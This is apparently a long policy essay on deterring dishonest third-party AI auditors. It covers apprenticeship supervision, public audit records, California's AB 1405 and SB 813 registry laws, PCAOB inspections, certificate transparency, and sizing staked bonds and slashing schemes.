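If every new auditor needs an established one as a supervisor, established auditors can limit their own competition by taking on few apprentices, keeping them on routine tasks for years, or refusing to certify that they are ready. To prevent this, universities and government institutes could supervise some apprentices, and an overseer could hear appeals from apprentices who believe their supervisors held them back.

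Apprentices may also learn bad habits. A supervisor who routinely drops findings after a phone call from the developer teaches apprentices that this is how the job works. Kalkar and colleagues warn that today's evaluators and developers' staff tend to think alike about AI risk, and training newcomers under the same few people would probably spread those views. Each apprentice could work under at least two supervisors from unconnected organisations, though this would be hard to arrange while so few such organisations exist.

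A supervisor might also approve a weak apprentice as a favour to a friend, or expect a favour in return years later. Former apprentices should therefore not back-check the people who trained them. Under NASBA's model law for US accounting, a state board can fine a licensed accountant, or take away their licence, for a false or misleading statement in support of someone else's application. An overseer of AI auditors could impose the same penalties, and investigate supervisors whose apprentices repeatedly failed back-checks.

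### Shorter routes for experienced people

Some newcomers already have most of the skills they need. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra training for academics, including graduate students, who could earn money and gain experience by working on audits. A researcher who has spent three years testing models could reasonably skip the limited technical tasks and begin with supervised audits.

Credit for past work need not make it easier for an auditor exposed as dishonest to return under a new name. To claim the credit, an applicant has to say where it did the work and name someone who can confirm it, which would reveal its old identity. But research experience is better evidence of skill than of honesty under pressure, so researchers should still have to spend time co-signing reports.

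An overseer could also promote apprentices faster if they find planted faults. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a similar practice, modelled on forensic laboratories, of hiding proficiency tests among evaluators' ordinary cases. Faster promotion would reward apprentices who do the work and let the best of them relieve the shortage sooner. However, the tests would not identify apprentices who could find a fault and then agree to hide it.

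Faster promotion also makes it cheaper for an exposed auditor to start again, because one with ten years' experience would easily find most of the planted faults. If it qualified in one year instead of two, K would fall from $1.6 million to $0.8 million. People would then have to recognise returning auditors about 70% of the time, up from 48%, to deter the $1 million lie. An overseer should therefore verify an apprentice's identity and work history before offering the shorter route.

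## Public records of auditors and their audits

An auditor exposed as dishonest loses work only from people who hear about it. Suppose the example auditor would lose $3.6 million if all its potential clients heard, but the news reaches only clients who account for a quarter of that sum. The auditor then loses $0.9 million, less than the $1 million it gained from the false report, so it would lie even if exposure were certain. If the chance of discovery is 30%, the news has to reach clients who account for at least 93% of the $3.6 million to deter the auditor from lying. A public record could spread the news that widely.

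### What a record has to contain

For each audit, a useful record would show:

- the auditor, the developer, the version of the system and the dates of the work
- the conclusion, in enough detail that later evidence could contradict it
- what the auditor had access to, and what it asked for and did not get
- who chose the auditor, who paid it and how much
- what people learned later, including the results of back-checks, corrections, related incidents and any finding of dishonesty

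The audit cards that Staufer and colleagues propose would cover most of the first four items. Nobody can fill in the last item when the report comes out, so someone has to keep updating the record for years.

Without that last item, a record is little more than a directory, because an auditor that signed three false reports would have the same kind of entry as one that signed three true ones. A directory still has some value if auditors must be listed in it to work, since an overseer can then remove them. But the threat of removal depends on the overseer's willingness to act, whereas a record of outcomes would let every hospital and insurer decide for itself which auditors to trust.

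Records can also make discovery more likely. If Delve's clients could have compared their compliance reports side by side, they would have noticed any copying much sooner.

### Choosing easy clients

An auditor can improve its record without doing better work by accepting only clients whose products are unlikely to have serious faults. Suppose 5% of simple AI products have a serious fault, compared with 60% of the most advanced models. Auditor A examines only simple products and misses 30% of the faults. Auditor B examines only advanced models and misses 10%. Over 20 audits each, A will miss about 0.3 faults and B about 1.2. A record that counts failed audits would make B look four times as bad as A, although B is much better at finding faults.

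A fairer measure would divide the missed faults by all the faults that later came to light, but A's 20 clients would have only about one fault among them, which is far too few to show that A misses 30% of faults.

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations in the early 1990s, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that hospitals and surgeons responded by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse as a result. The adjustments evidently missed some of what surgeons could see. AI auditors whose records are public could likewise avoid the most dangerous systems, which most need a good audit.

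An overseer could reduce this problem by sorting systems into risk categories before anyone audits them and comparing auditors only within a category. Assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat trial, would work better because auditors could no longer pick their clients. But random assignment needs many auditors who can examine the most advanced models, and there are still few.

### California's two laws

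California will soon have an official directory of AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary higher tier.

The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law, so it would not cover a study of a model's abilities unrelated to that law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering.

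The law gave the state's Government Operations Agency until the same date to open the registry, but the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought that deadline forward to 1 December 2027. Mondaq gives the registry deadline as 1 December 2027 in one place and 1 May 2027 in another, but the order sets the May deadline for the SB 813 criteria. The order does not bring forward the ban on unregistered auditors, so registration could be open for 13 months before it becomes compulsory.

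Under independence rules, registered auditors may not audit their own work or take on a client if they have an interest, other than a reasonable fee, that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who held a responsible job in the area under audit at that company in the previous 12 months. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.

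However, auditors may take such a job the day after the audit ends. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have made them wait 12 months. That version also expressly prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report. The enacted law does not contain that prohibition.

An auditor that invented results would still break the law in other ways. It must exercise impartial judgement, give the client the documentation behind its results, and describe any important gaps in its evidence or access. It must also sign and date a statement that it conducted the audit lawfully. This statement is about how the auditor did the work, so an investigator could prove it false without determining whether the AI system was safe.

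The auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. That covers most of the delays discussed so far, but the auditor holds the documents itself, so a dishonest one could destroy or alter them.

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. The agency may investigate but does not have to. It can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" the removal. The law doesn't specify how an auditor could cure a false report. If issuing a corrected report were enough, an auditor caught lying might keep its registration.

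Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on independence and report contents by following their own professional standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

### What the public will and will not see

AB 1405 requires the agency to publish whatever auditors submit when they register. Neither law requires anyone to publish an audit.

| Information | Will the public see it? | Who will have it |
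|---|---|---|
| Auditor's business name, contact details, registration number, credentials and services | Yes | Everyone |
| California laws under which it conducts audits | Yes | Everyone |
| Its standard operating procedure | Yes, except for trade secrets | The auditor has the full version |
| Names of its owners and of the people who do the audits | Not required | The auditor |
| Its clients, its fees and the dates of its audits | Not required | The auditor and its clients |
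| Audit reports, including the signed statements | Not required | The client and the auditor |
| Misconduct reports | Not required | The agency, which keeps them until ten years after the auditor leaves the registry |
| Removals and the reasons for them | Not required | The agency and the auditor |

A hospital could therefore check that an auditor is registered, but could not learn from the registry whom it has audited or whether any of its reports proved wrong. If the agency removed an auditor, its entry might disappear from the list. Since auditors register by business name, the owners could try to register a new company, and its public entry would not have to show its connection to the old one.

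The agency can adopt regulations to carry out the law and set further professional standards for auditors. It could probably improve the registry somewhat on its own, for example by publishing removals. It is less clear whether the agency could require auditors to publish their client lists.

### The voluntary higher tier

SB 813 lets an auditor apply to become an "independent verification organisation" by demonstrating expertise in assessing AI risks. Its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary, and the law does not require developers to hire such an organisation. Under the executive order, the agency must publish the requirements by 1 May 2027.

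According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), when deciding whether to suspend or end a designation, the agency must consider material misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and conduct that calls the organisation's integrity into question. SB 813 therefore includes the explicit reference to false reports that was dropped from AB 1405, but it applies only to auditors that volunteer for the higher tier.

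Each organisation must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding. It can redact this report to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions in any published version. The law does not require the report to list the organisation's audits or their outcomes.

The designation could still become valuable enough to deter lying. If a company is sued over harm from its AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor, according to Mondaq. Developers would then pay more for an auditor whose audits could help them in court, and an auditor that lost its designation would lose that premium. Lawsuits may also expose false reports, because a developer that relies on an audit in its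 defence will probably have to show it to the other side.

### The November recommendations

In his order, Newsom also asked for recommendations, due by 16 November 2026, on strengthening the state's AI laws. The Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and then produced the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. One of the experts was Gillian Hadfield, who had earlier proposed verifiers with the power to penalise developers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's main proposals, including compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

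The report also proposes that the state license verifiers and revoke the licences of any that lack independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers. The month before, METR's Rif Saurous told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

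Verifiers would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu Agency. Regulators could then compare an auditor's findings across clients and with later incidents, which no outsider can do now. The report also recommends that developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days, which would help regulators keep that comparison up to date.

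None of this is law yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December.

### Objections from business groups

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, opposed AB 1405 in 2025 because it considered AI auditing immature. It said the field lacked comprehensive standards for audits, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct, and sufficient resources. It preferred that companies assess the impact of their own systems. In 2026 the BSA also called SB 813 premature. It warned that official designations could favour particular testing methods too early and lead people to expect a state-approved verifier where other safeguards would suit better.

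Another coalition of industry groups, including TechNet, objected to the whistleblower protections in AB 1405. It argued that existing law already protects employees who report wrongdoing and that a second set of rules could confuse them about where to report.

Supporters answered that the field will not mature without some structure. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, argued that AB 1405 would help create standard practices and a profession of qualified auditors. Oakland Privacy thought a registry would help companies that had never commissioned an audit find an auditor. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said of companies assessing themselves that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

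The trade groups' concern about standards is reasonable. If experts can't yet agree on how to judge whether a model is safe, a state that scored auditors on their judgements would often punish good ones. But a state doesn't need a mature science of AI safety to record who audited whom, who paid, and whether the auditor ran the tests it listed. AB 1405 avoids unfair scores by publishing no outcomes, but this also removes most of the registry's value as a deterrent.

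### AEF-1 and a live tracker

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems. It sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluators' independence, their access to the system, and how openly they report their work. If a record showed whether each audit met the standard, readers could quickly spot those done under poor conditions. An auditor that claimed to meet the standard when it did not would also have made a specific false statement. However, a dishonest auditor could still meet the standard.

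A live tracker of audits could list each audit when the developer and auditor sign a contract, then update the entry as the work proceeds. Readers could see, for example, that an audit began in March and had no published result by December. If entries appeared only when results were published, developers could commission several audits and hide the unfavourable ones.

An audit may go unfinished for innocent reasons, such as the developer cancelling the product or the auditor running out of staff. Whoever runs the tracker could ask both sides for an explanation and publish the two answers separately. Auditors' contracts would also need to bar the developer from vetoing the entry or, as in METR's pilot, withdrawing silently.

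Auditors or developers who paid for the tracker could influence how it describes them. A regulator running it could require entries. A university or nonprofit could start sooner but would depend on voluntary submissions, which auditors with the most to hide would be least likely to make.

### Inspection reports on US accounting firms

The longest-running comparable record covers the accounting firms that audit US listed companies. Their regulator, the PCAOB, annually inspects firms with more than 100 such clients and inspects the others at least once every three years. It examines a selection of each firm's audits and publishes a report on the firm.

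The public part of a PCAOB inspection report describes audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. This happened in 46% of the audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest US firms, the figures were 26% and 20%. These rates overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors mostly choose audits that seem likely to have problems. An audit can also lack enough evidence even when the client's accounts are correct.

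The PCAOB's reports do not name the clients whose audits were deficient, so an investor can't tell whether a particular company's audit was one of them. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls also stay secret if the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. Disciplinary cases are normally confidential until they end, so a firm accused of serious misconduct can keep winning clients who don't know about the accusation.

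Clients seem to pay little attention to the PCAOB's ordinary inspection reports. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that firms' market shares did not respond to them. More damning disclosures do have an effect. Nagy (2014), in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, found that firms lost market share after the PCAOB released criticisms they had failed to address. In 2007 the PCAOB publicly censured Deloitte and fined it $1 million over one audit. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015) found that Deloitte then had more trouble keeping clients and raising fees than its large rivals, though its audits did not measurably improve.

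Inspections may improve audits even when clients ignore the reports. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the US. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these firms with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls, and their clients appeared to manipulate earnings less. Countries that blocked inspections may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors respond to the prospect of inspection.

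Auditors can also cheat to improve their inspection results. KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. An overseer of AI auditors would also have to keep its list of planned back-checks from leaking.

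### How browser makers catch bad certificate issuers

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to make sure the site belongs to the bank. Private companies issue these certificates after checking who controls the site. Like most auditors, they collect their fees from the party they vouch for.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created more than 500 false certificates. Someone used a false certificate for Google's sites to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. In July DigiNotar noticed the break-in but did not tell the public. The false Google certificate came to light in late August, only after an Iranian user reported a browser warning. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

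Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record website certificates. An issuer submits each certificate to several logs, which return signed receipts. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these receipts. Each log combines the fingerprints of all its entries into one short code, so anyone who saved an earlier code can detect a later attempt to delete or alter an entry. Site owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

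The logs helped expose Symantec, then one of the largest issuers. In 2015 Google found that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's own sites without permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates, but Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec's own count later passed 2,500. After an outside researcher found further problems in 2017, Google announced that Chrome would phase out trust in Symantec's existing certificates by October 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert, so Symantec's owners still kept substantial value.

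In 2024, Google stopped Chrome from accepting new certificates from Entrust because the company had repeatedly broken rules and failed to keep its promises to improve. Google did not accuse Entrust of fraud. Chrome kept accepting certificates issued by a cutoff date in November until they expired, which gave websites time to switch. Entrust sold its public certificate business the following year.

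This gradual method would help with firms that seem too important to close, as ChuoAoyama once seemed. An overseer could immediately stop accepting new attestations from a dishonest AI auditor, and let the old ones stand only until another auditor had checked them, starting with those for the most dangerous systems.

Certificate logs work well because site owners know which certificates they requested and want to find any false ones, and because a few browser makers can shut an issuer out of most of the market. AI audits lack both advantages. A developer that knows its audit is false may welcome it, and the customers, insurers and governments that rely on AI audits would each have to decide separately to stop trusting an auditor. A large insurer or a regulator could supply some of the browser makers' power by accepting only attestations that appear in a public log.

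### Confidentiality and defamation

Confidentiality limits what a public record can show. Even a tracker entry might reveal that a developer has an unreleased model, and a full audit report would reveal far more. But auditors can often publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators publish a review of each developer's risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluators disagreed with the report's main claims. The proposal, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would require evaluators to protect confidential information but otherwise let them publish almost anything, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review.

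An auditor could also put a cryptographic fingerprint of its full report in a public log on the day it signs. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but it would prevent the auditor from quietly rewriting the report after an incident. A regulator and an insurer could use it to confirm that they had received the same version.

Delaying publication until the model is out of use could make some details harmless to release, but it would also weaken deterrence. If the chance of discovery were 50%, the example auditor's expected loss from lying would be $1.8 million. A five-year delay would reduce that to about $1.06 million, barely enough to deter a lie worth $1 million to the auditor, and a six-year delay would make it too small to do so. A finding that an auditor lied should therefore come out as soon as any appeal is over, even if the technical evidence has to stay secret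 for longer.

A regulator could publish totals instead, such as how many of an auditor's reports it had checked and how many had serious discrepancies. But if an auditor has only three clients, readers may easily guess which one a discrepancy concerns.

Anyone who publishes an accusation of dishonesty also risks a defamation suit. Truth is a defence in the US, but a small nonprofit running a tracker might not have the money to prove its claims in court, and could delete an accurate entry after a threatening letter. A regulator's formal finding is safer to repeat, since most US states protect people who accurately report what official records contain.

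A private tracker should therefore stick to facts it can document. It could report that an auditor gave a model's score as 61% and that a back-check of the same saved version got 41%, and print the auditor's explanation beside the figures. It should not publish unverified complaints, because an angry developer or a competitor could file false ones to ruin an honest auditor. That risk gives California good reason not to publish every misconduct report it receives, but it does not justify withholding a removal after the auditor has had a chance to contest it.

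## Staked bonds and their size

Bonds are most useful against auditors whom reputation deters least, such as those that are new, about to retire or able to change their names. But bonds are expensive, and someone has to decide when an auditor has forfeited one.

### Bonds for law enforcers

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how a government could stop its enforcers from taking bribes. One of their answers was to monitor them and pay them enough that they would not want to lose the job.

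Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector could take a $10,000 bribe in each of two years, with a 20% chance each time of being caught and losing both the job and the bribe. In the second year, taking the bribe means an 80% chance of keeping $10,000 and a 20% chance of losing the extra pay that comes with the job. The inspector does at least as well by staying honest if that extra pay is at least $40,000. In the first year, the inspector also risks losing the next year's $40,000, so extra pay of about $1,900 that year is enough if the interest rate is 5%.

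The extra pay over the two years has a present value of $40,000. The government can recover this cost by charging new inspectors a $40,000 entrance fee, which works like a bond. An honest inspector earns interest on it in the first year and gets it back in the second. The threat of dismissal is as strong as before, and the government no longer pays for it. However, the inspector has to find $40,000 before earning anything.

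### The life of a bond

An auditor should fund its bond with its own money. If the developer lent it the money and quietly agreed to bear any loss, the auditor would have nothing at stake. An overseer could require auditors to disclose where the money came from and forbid them to insure the bond.

The developer shouldn't hold the bond, because the developer could threaten to keep the money after a harsh but honest report. A bank could hold it in escrow, releasing it only on conditions agreed in advance. In software protocols, a program on a blockchain does this.

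The bond has to stay locked long enough for someone to expose a lie. In *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), companies that run AI models for others post a stake that they can lose for returning false results. Anyone can challenge a result within a fixed window, after which it becomes final. That works because a challenger can rerun the calculation immediately. For AI audits, the lock might have to last several years. An auditor could keep one bond in place for as long as it stayed in business, but even after leaving the trade it would get the money back only when the challenge period for its last report had ended.

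Forfeiture should require proof of dishonesty. If the bond paid out whenever an audited system caused harm, it would be a kind of insurance, and honest auditors would have to charge more to cover harm that wasn't their fault.

Whoever decides on forfeiture should not profit from it. An overseer that kept the money would have a reason to convict. A corrupt official with the power to take millions of dollars from an auditor could extort honest auditors, or let a dishonest one off for a smaller payment. The auditor should therefore be able to appeal to a court or an independent arbitrator.

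A bond also gives regulators a penalty short of closing a firm. Japan's regulator worried about leaving ChuoAoyama's clients without an auditor. Taking part of a firm's bond hurts the owners but lets the firm keep working.

Becker and Stigler's other method of paying enforcers made them partners with the victims in claiming compensation. Similarly, part of a forfeited bond could go to people harmed by the false report and part to whoever exposed it. In EigenAI, successful challengers and the verifiers who rerun the calculation get shares, and the system may destroy the rest or put it in a common fund.

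But rewards for exposing a lie create a loophole. An auditor that expected exposure could get a friend to report the lie first and share the reward. If the reward were 30% of the bond, the auditor and friend together would lose only 70%, and the bond would have to be 43% larger to impose the same loss.

### How large the bond has to be

With a bond of size B, the deterrence condition becomes

G ≤ p·(s·V + B)

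so the bond has to be at least

B ≥ G/p − s·V

The example auditor gains $1 million (G) from a false report and would lose $3.6 million of future rent (s·V) if exposed. At a discovery probability of 10%, it needs a bond of $6.4 million. At 30%, it needs none. Auditors with less future rent to lose need larger bonds:

| Discovery probability | Established auditor | Auditor leaving in three years | Auditor that can return under a new name for $1.6 million | Auditor with no rent |
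|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $16.4 million | $19.0 million | $18.4 million | $20.0 million |
| 10% | $6.4 million | $9.0 million | $8.4 million | $10.0 million |
| 20% | $1.4 million | $4.0 million | $3.4 million | $5.0 million |
| 30% | None | $2.4 million | $1.7 million | $3.3 million |
| 50% | None | $1.0 million | $0.4 million | $2.0 million |

The bonds in the table are sized for an auditor that keeps its gain from lying even when exposed. If the overseer could always recover that gain too, as in the inspector example, each bond would be $1 million smaller.

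An auditor that lies several times before anyone finds out can lose its bond only once. Suppose the established auditor has nine reports outstanding, each with an independent 10% chance of discovery if it is false. The auditor could gain $9 million by lying in all of them, with a 61% chance that at least one lie is discovered. Deterring this takes a bond of about $11.1 million, far less than nine separate bonds of $6.4 million each, so a single bond that covers all of an auditor's recent work is usually better.

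Large bonds are risky for honest auditors if the overseer often makes mistakes. Suppose an auditor has a 5% chance of losing its bond and reputation after an honest report, and a 10% chance after a false one. Lying then adds only 5 percentage points to the risk, so to deter it, the bond has to rise to $16.4 million. An honest auditor would expect to lose $820,000 of its bond per report, which is more than Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the price of a basic audit, so few would accept those terms.

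### What it costs to lock the money up

The net carrying cost of a bond is what the auditor pays, or gives up, to tie up the money, minus any interest the bond earns. At 8% a year, a $6.4 million bond costs $0.51 million a year. The example auditor's total rent is $0.5 million a year, so it would do better to leave the business unless it could raise its fees. If it stayed, it would have no future rent to lose, so the bond would have to grow to $10 million to compensate.

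Clients therefore have to pay for the bond. If the auditor writes three reports a year, each has to cost about $170,000 more, which would add 28–57% to the price of an AAL-1 audit.

Clients could instead pay the auditor enough extra rent to deter it without a bond, but that would cost them about $0.89 million a year. A bond can be cheaper because an honest auditor gets it back, whereas the clients never recover the extra rent. In this example, the bond is cheaper if its carrying cost is below about 14%.

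The money might be better spent on improving checks. For $300,000–600,000 a year, roughly what the bond costs, an overseer could have someone redo the work behind one of the auditor's three reports, chosen at random. If this proved dishonesty in half of the false reports it checked, the probability of discovery would rise from 10% to about 25%, and the auditor would need a bond of only $0.4 million.

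Small auditors usually pay more to borrow. If the annual carrying cost were 3% for a global consulting firm and 15% for a start-up, the $6.4 million bond would cost the firm $0.19 million a year and the start-up $0.96 million. A uniform bond could therefore drive specialist auditors out of a field that already has too few of them.

As a nonprofit, METR may earn no financial rent. If only financial incentives counted, it would then need a $10 million bond at a discovery probability of 10%, or about 14% of the roughly $71 million in commitments it announced in August 2026. METR's staff have other reasons to be honest, which might justify a smaller bond, but an overseer couldn't tell how much smaller. If METR forfeited the bond, much of the loss would fall on its donors and on the projects it could no longer fund.

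A donor could guarantee the bond instead of handing over cash, which would leave the nonprofit free to spend its money. Small auditors could also guarantee each other's bonds, which would give them a reason to watch each other. But they would also have a reason to help hide each other's lies, since exposure would cost them all money.

An overseer could also set the bond separately for each audit. If a lie has a 10% chance of being discovered, the example auditor's future rent is enough to deter any lie worth up to $360,000, so it could audit minor products without a bond.

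A firm's bond does little to deter an employee. If a lie had a 10% chance of being discovered, a lead evaluator who owned 5% of the example firm would expect to lose only $32,000 of the $6.4 million bond by lying. The firm could give its evaluators more to lose by deferring part of their salaries for years. If it held back $50,000 a year from each evaluator for five years, each would have $250,000 at stake.

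### Surety bonds and withheld fees

With a surety bond, another company, the surety, promises to pay if the auditor forfeits the bond. The surety charges a yearly fee, and if it has to pay, it can demand the money back from the auditor. If the fee were 2%, a $6.4 million surety bond would cost $128,000 a year, a quarter of the carrying cost of cash.

But if the auditor has only $0.5 million, the surety can recover no more than that, so the auditor risks $0.5 million rather than $6.4 million. The surety could demand collateral for the full amount, which would make the bond about as expensive as cash. It could also inspect the auditor's work before agreeing to back the auditor. These inspections may be the main benefit of a surety, because it has its own money at risk and can refuse auditors it distrusts.

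If clients withhold part of each fee, the auditor doesn't need a large sum at the start. Suppose clients paid $450,000 per report and put 30% of it into escrow for three years. At three reports a year, the auditor would eventually have about $1.2 million at stake. That is far less than $6.4 million, but more than the $0.4 million needed once someone repeats a third of its reports.

The auditor still has to pay its staff while it waits for the money in escrow, and a new auditor has almost nothing in escrow when it signs its first report. The developer must also have no say in when the money is released, or it could delay payment to an auditor that had criticised it.

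### Lawsuits, limited liability and insurance

The threat of a lawsuit from people harmed by a false audit can be a poor substitute for a bond if the auditor has few assets. Damages can far exceed any bond an auditor would agree to post, but limited liability usually means that creditors can take a company's assets but not its owners' other property. If the example auditor had assets of $0.5 million, a $50 million judgment would cost it no more than a $0.5 million one. At a discovery probability of 10%, its total expected loss from lying would be $0.41 million, well below the $1 million gain.

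An auditing firm can make itself harder to punish by paying out its profits every year and keeping little in the bank. But if its bond is held in escrow, the firm cannot hide or spend that money before a case reaches court.

Liability insurance makes victims more likely to be compensated, but it also reduces what an auditor stands to lose by lying. Suppose a lie causes $5 million in damages, and the auditor has enough assets to pay them. Without insurance, a 10% chance of having to pay is an expected loss of $500,000. If an insurer pays everything above the first $250,000, the expected loss falls to $25,000. Higher premiums afterwards would restore some of the deterrent, but an auditor about to leave the business wouldn't have to pay them.

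Insurers commonly refuse to cover deliberate fraud, which helps deterrence but can leave the victims with nothing. Many cases settle without anyone establishing what the auditor knew, which makes the exclusion less useful because a dishonest auditor that settles a negligence claim may still get its insurer to pay.

Lawsuits can hurt honest auditors too. A developer might sue over an honest report that lowered its share price. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a limited legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow good practice. Developers could offer some of this protection immediately by promising in their contracts not to retaliate.

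Protection on these terms would not cover an auditor that invented test results. But ending every lawsuit before the other side could see the auditor's internal messages would be a mistake, since those may be the only proof that it lied. Brundage and colleagues also warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

That gap could easily open if audits also gave developers legal protection. Connecticut passed a law this spring creating a pilot scheme for licensed verifiers, whose certification will help companies defend themselves in court but won't fully shield them. If verifiers also had a broad safe harbour, someone harmed by a certified system might struggle to recover anything from the company or the verifier. An auditor could instead be protected from large claims over honest mistakes but still forfeit its bond for lying. Even then, a $6.4 million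 bond would cover very little of the damage from a major accident.

### Insurers' own capital

An insurer can lose its own money on a bad audit even if nobody proves that the auditor lied. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers put their own capital behind their assessments of risk. This would replace the usual arrangement, in which a developer chooses and pays its verifier.

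Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $50 million and relies on an auditor's estimate that the chance of a claim for the full amount is 1% a year. The insurer expects to pay out $0.5 million a year, so it might charge a yearly premium of $0.7 million. If the true chance is 10%, it will pay out an average of $5 million a year. The insurer therefore has good reason to spend several hundred thousand dollars on an honest audit, and perhaps more on checking the auditor.

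But a disaster that did $10 billion of damage would cost the insurer the same $50 million as a much smaller accident. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI systems than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced ones. Some insurers have taken steps to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others have started to sell special cover for it.

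An auditor hired by an insurer could still take a bribe from the developer. Compulsory insurance mostly changes who has a reason to detect the bribe, so it would work best alongside a bond or another penalty for the auditor.

### Software that stakes and slashes auditors

It is unclear whether any AI auditor has posted a bond of this kind. The most detailed designs come from software protocols in which participants put up digital money, called a stake, and the software takes some of it if they break the rules. This penalty is called slashing.

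*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* describes SIGIL, a system in which at least five auditors vote on the safety of each AI add-on. An auditor who votes with the majority earns a reward that grows with its reputation, while one who votes against the majority loses twice the standard reward. Auditors also post a separate bond that they lose if they leak a developer's confidential material, though according to the paper, tracing a leak to one auditor is an unsolved problem.

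The paper simulated 20 auditors over 600 rounds of voting, with five chosen for each round. A correct vote earned 0.56 credits and an incorrect one cost 1.12.

| Type of auditor | Credits at the end (100 at the start) | Reputation at the end (100 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 189 | 745 |
| Correct 80% of the time | 148 | 327 |
| Malicious, correct 30% of the time | 0 | 6 |
| Malicious, but dishonest in only half of its votes | 35 | 12 |

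The penalty must be neither too low nor too high. When it was 1.5 times the reward, auditors who were right only 65% of the time still made money. When it was four times the reward, auditors who were right 80% of the time lost about 65 credits, so reasonably good auditors would have left.

The paper also argues that honest voting is the only equilibrium of a single round, even if a developer offers a bribe. But it assumes that nobody would pay a bribe larger than the penalty, and that all other auditors vote truthfully. For an AAL-1 audit, a penalty of twice the fee would be $0.6–1.2 million. A developer about to launch an important model might well offer more than that.

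*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) divides an AI model's written reasoning into small segments and has computer programs, AI models and people check them. In its main numerical example, a human auditor gains 6 units for a correct vote and may lose 8 for an incorrect one. An honest auditor who is wrong 30% of the time gains an average of 3 units per segment, while a malicious one loses an average of 4. Over a day of 1,440 segments, the malicious auditor's chance of at least breaking even is less than 1 in 10²⁷.

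That tiny probability does not account for bribes. A bribe of more than 7 units per segment would make the malicious auditor better off than the honest one. An incorrect vote also leads to slashing 50% of the time for an auditor with the worst reputation, but only 20% of the time for one with a perfect reputation. An auditor with a perfect reputation would therefore lose an average of only 1.6 units on its first false vote. The leniency makes sense for honest mistakes, but it makes a good reputation more profitable to abuse.

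The two systems also differ in how much influence money can buy. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the framework, gives more weight to the votes of auditors with larger stakes and reports a guarantee of correct results with up to 30% malicious participation. SIGIL weights votes only by reputation, because otherwise a rich attacker could buy control of the result. SIGIL's choice looks safer for AI audits, since the developers with the most to gain from a false report are extremely rich.

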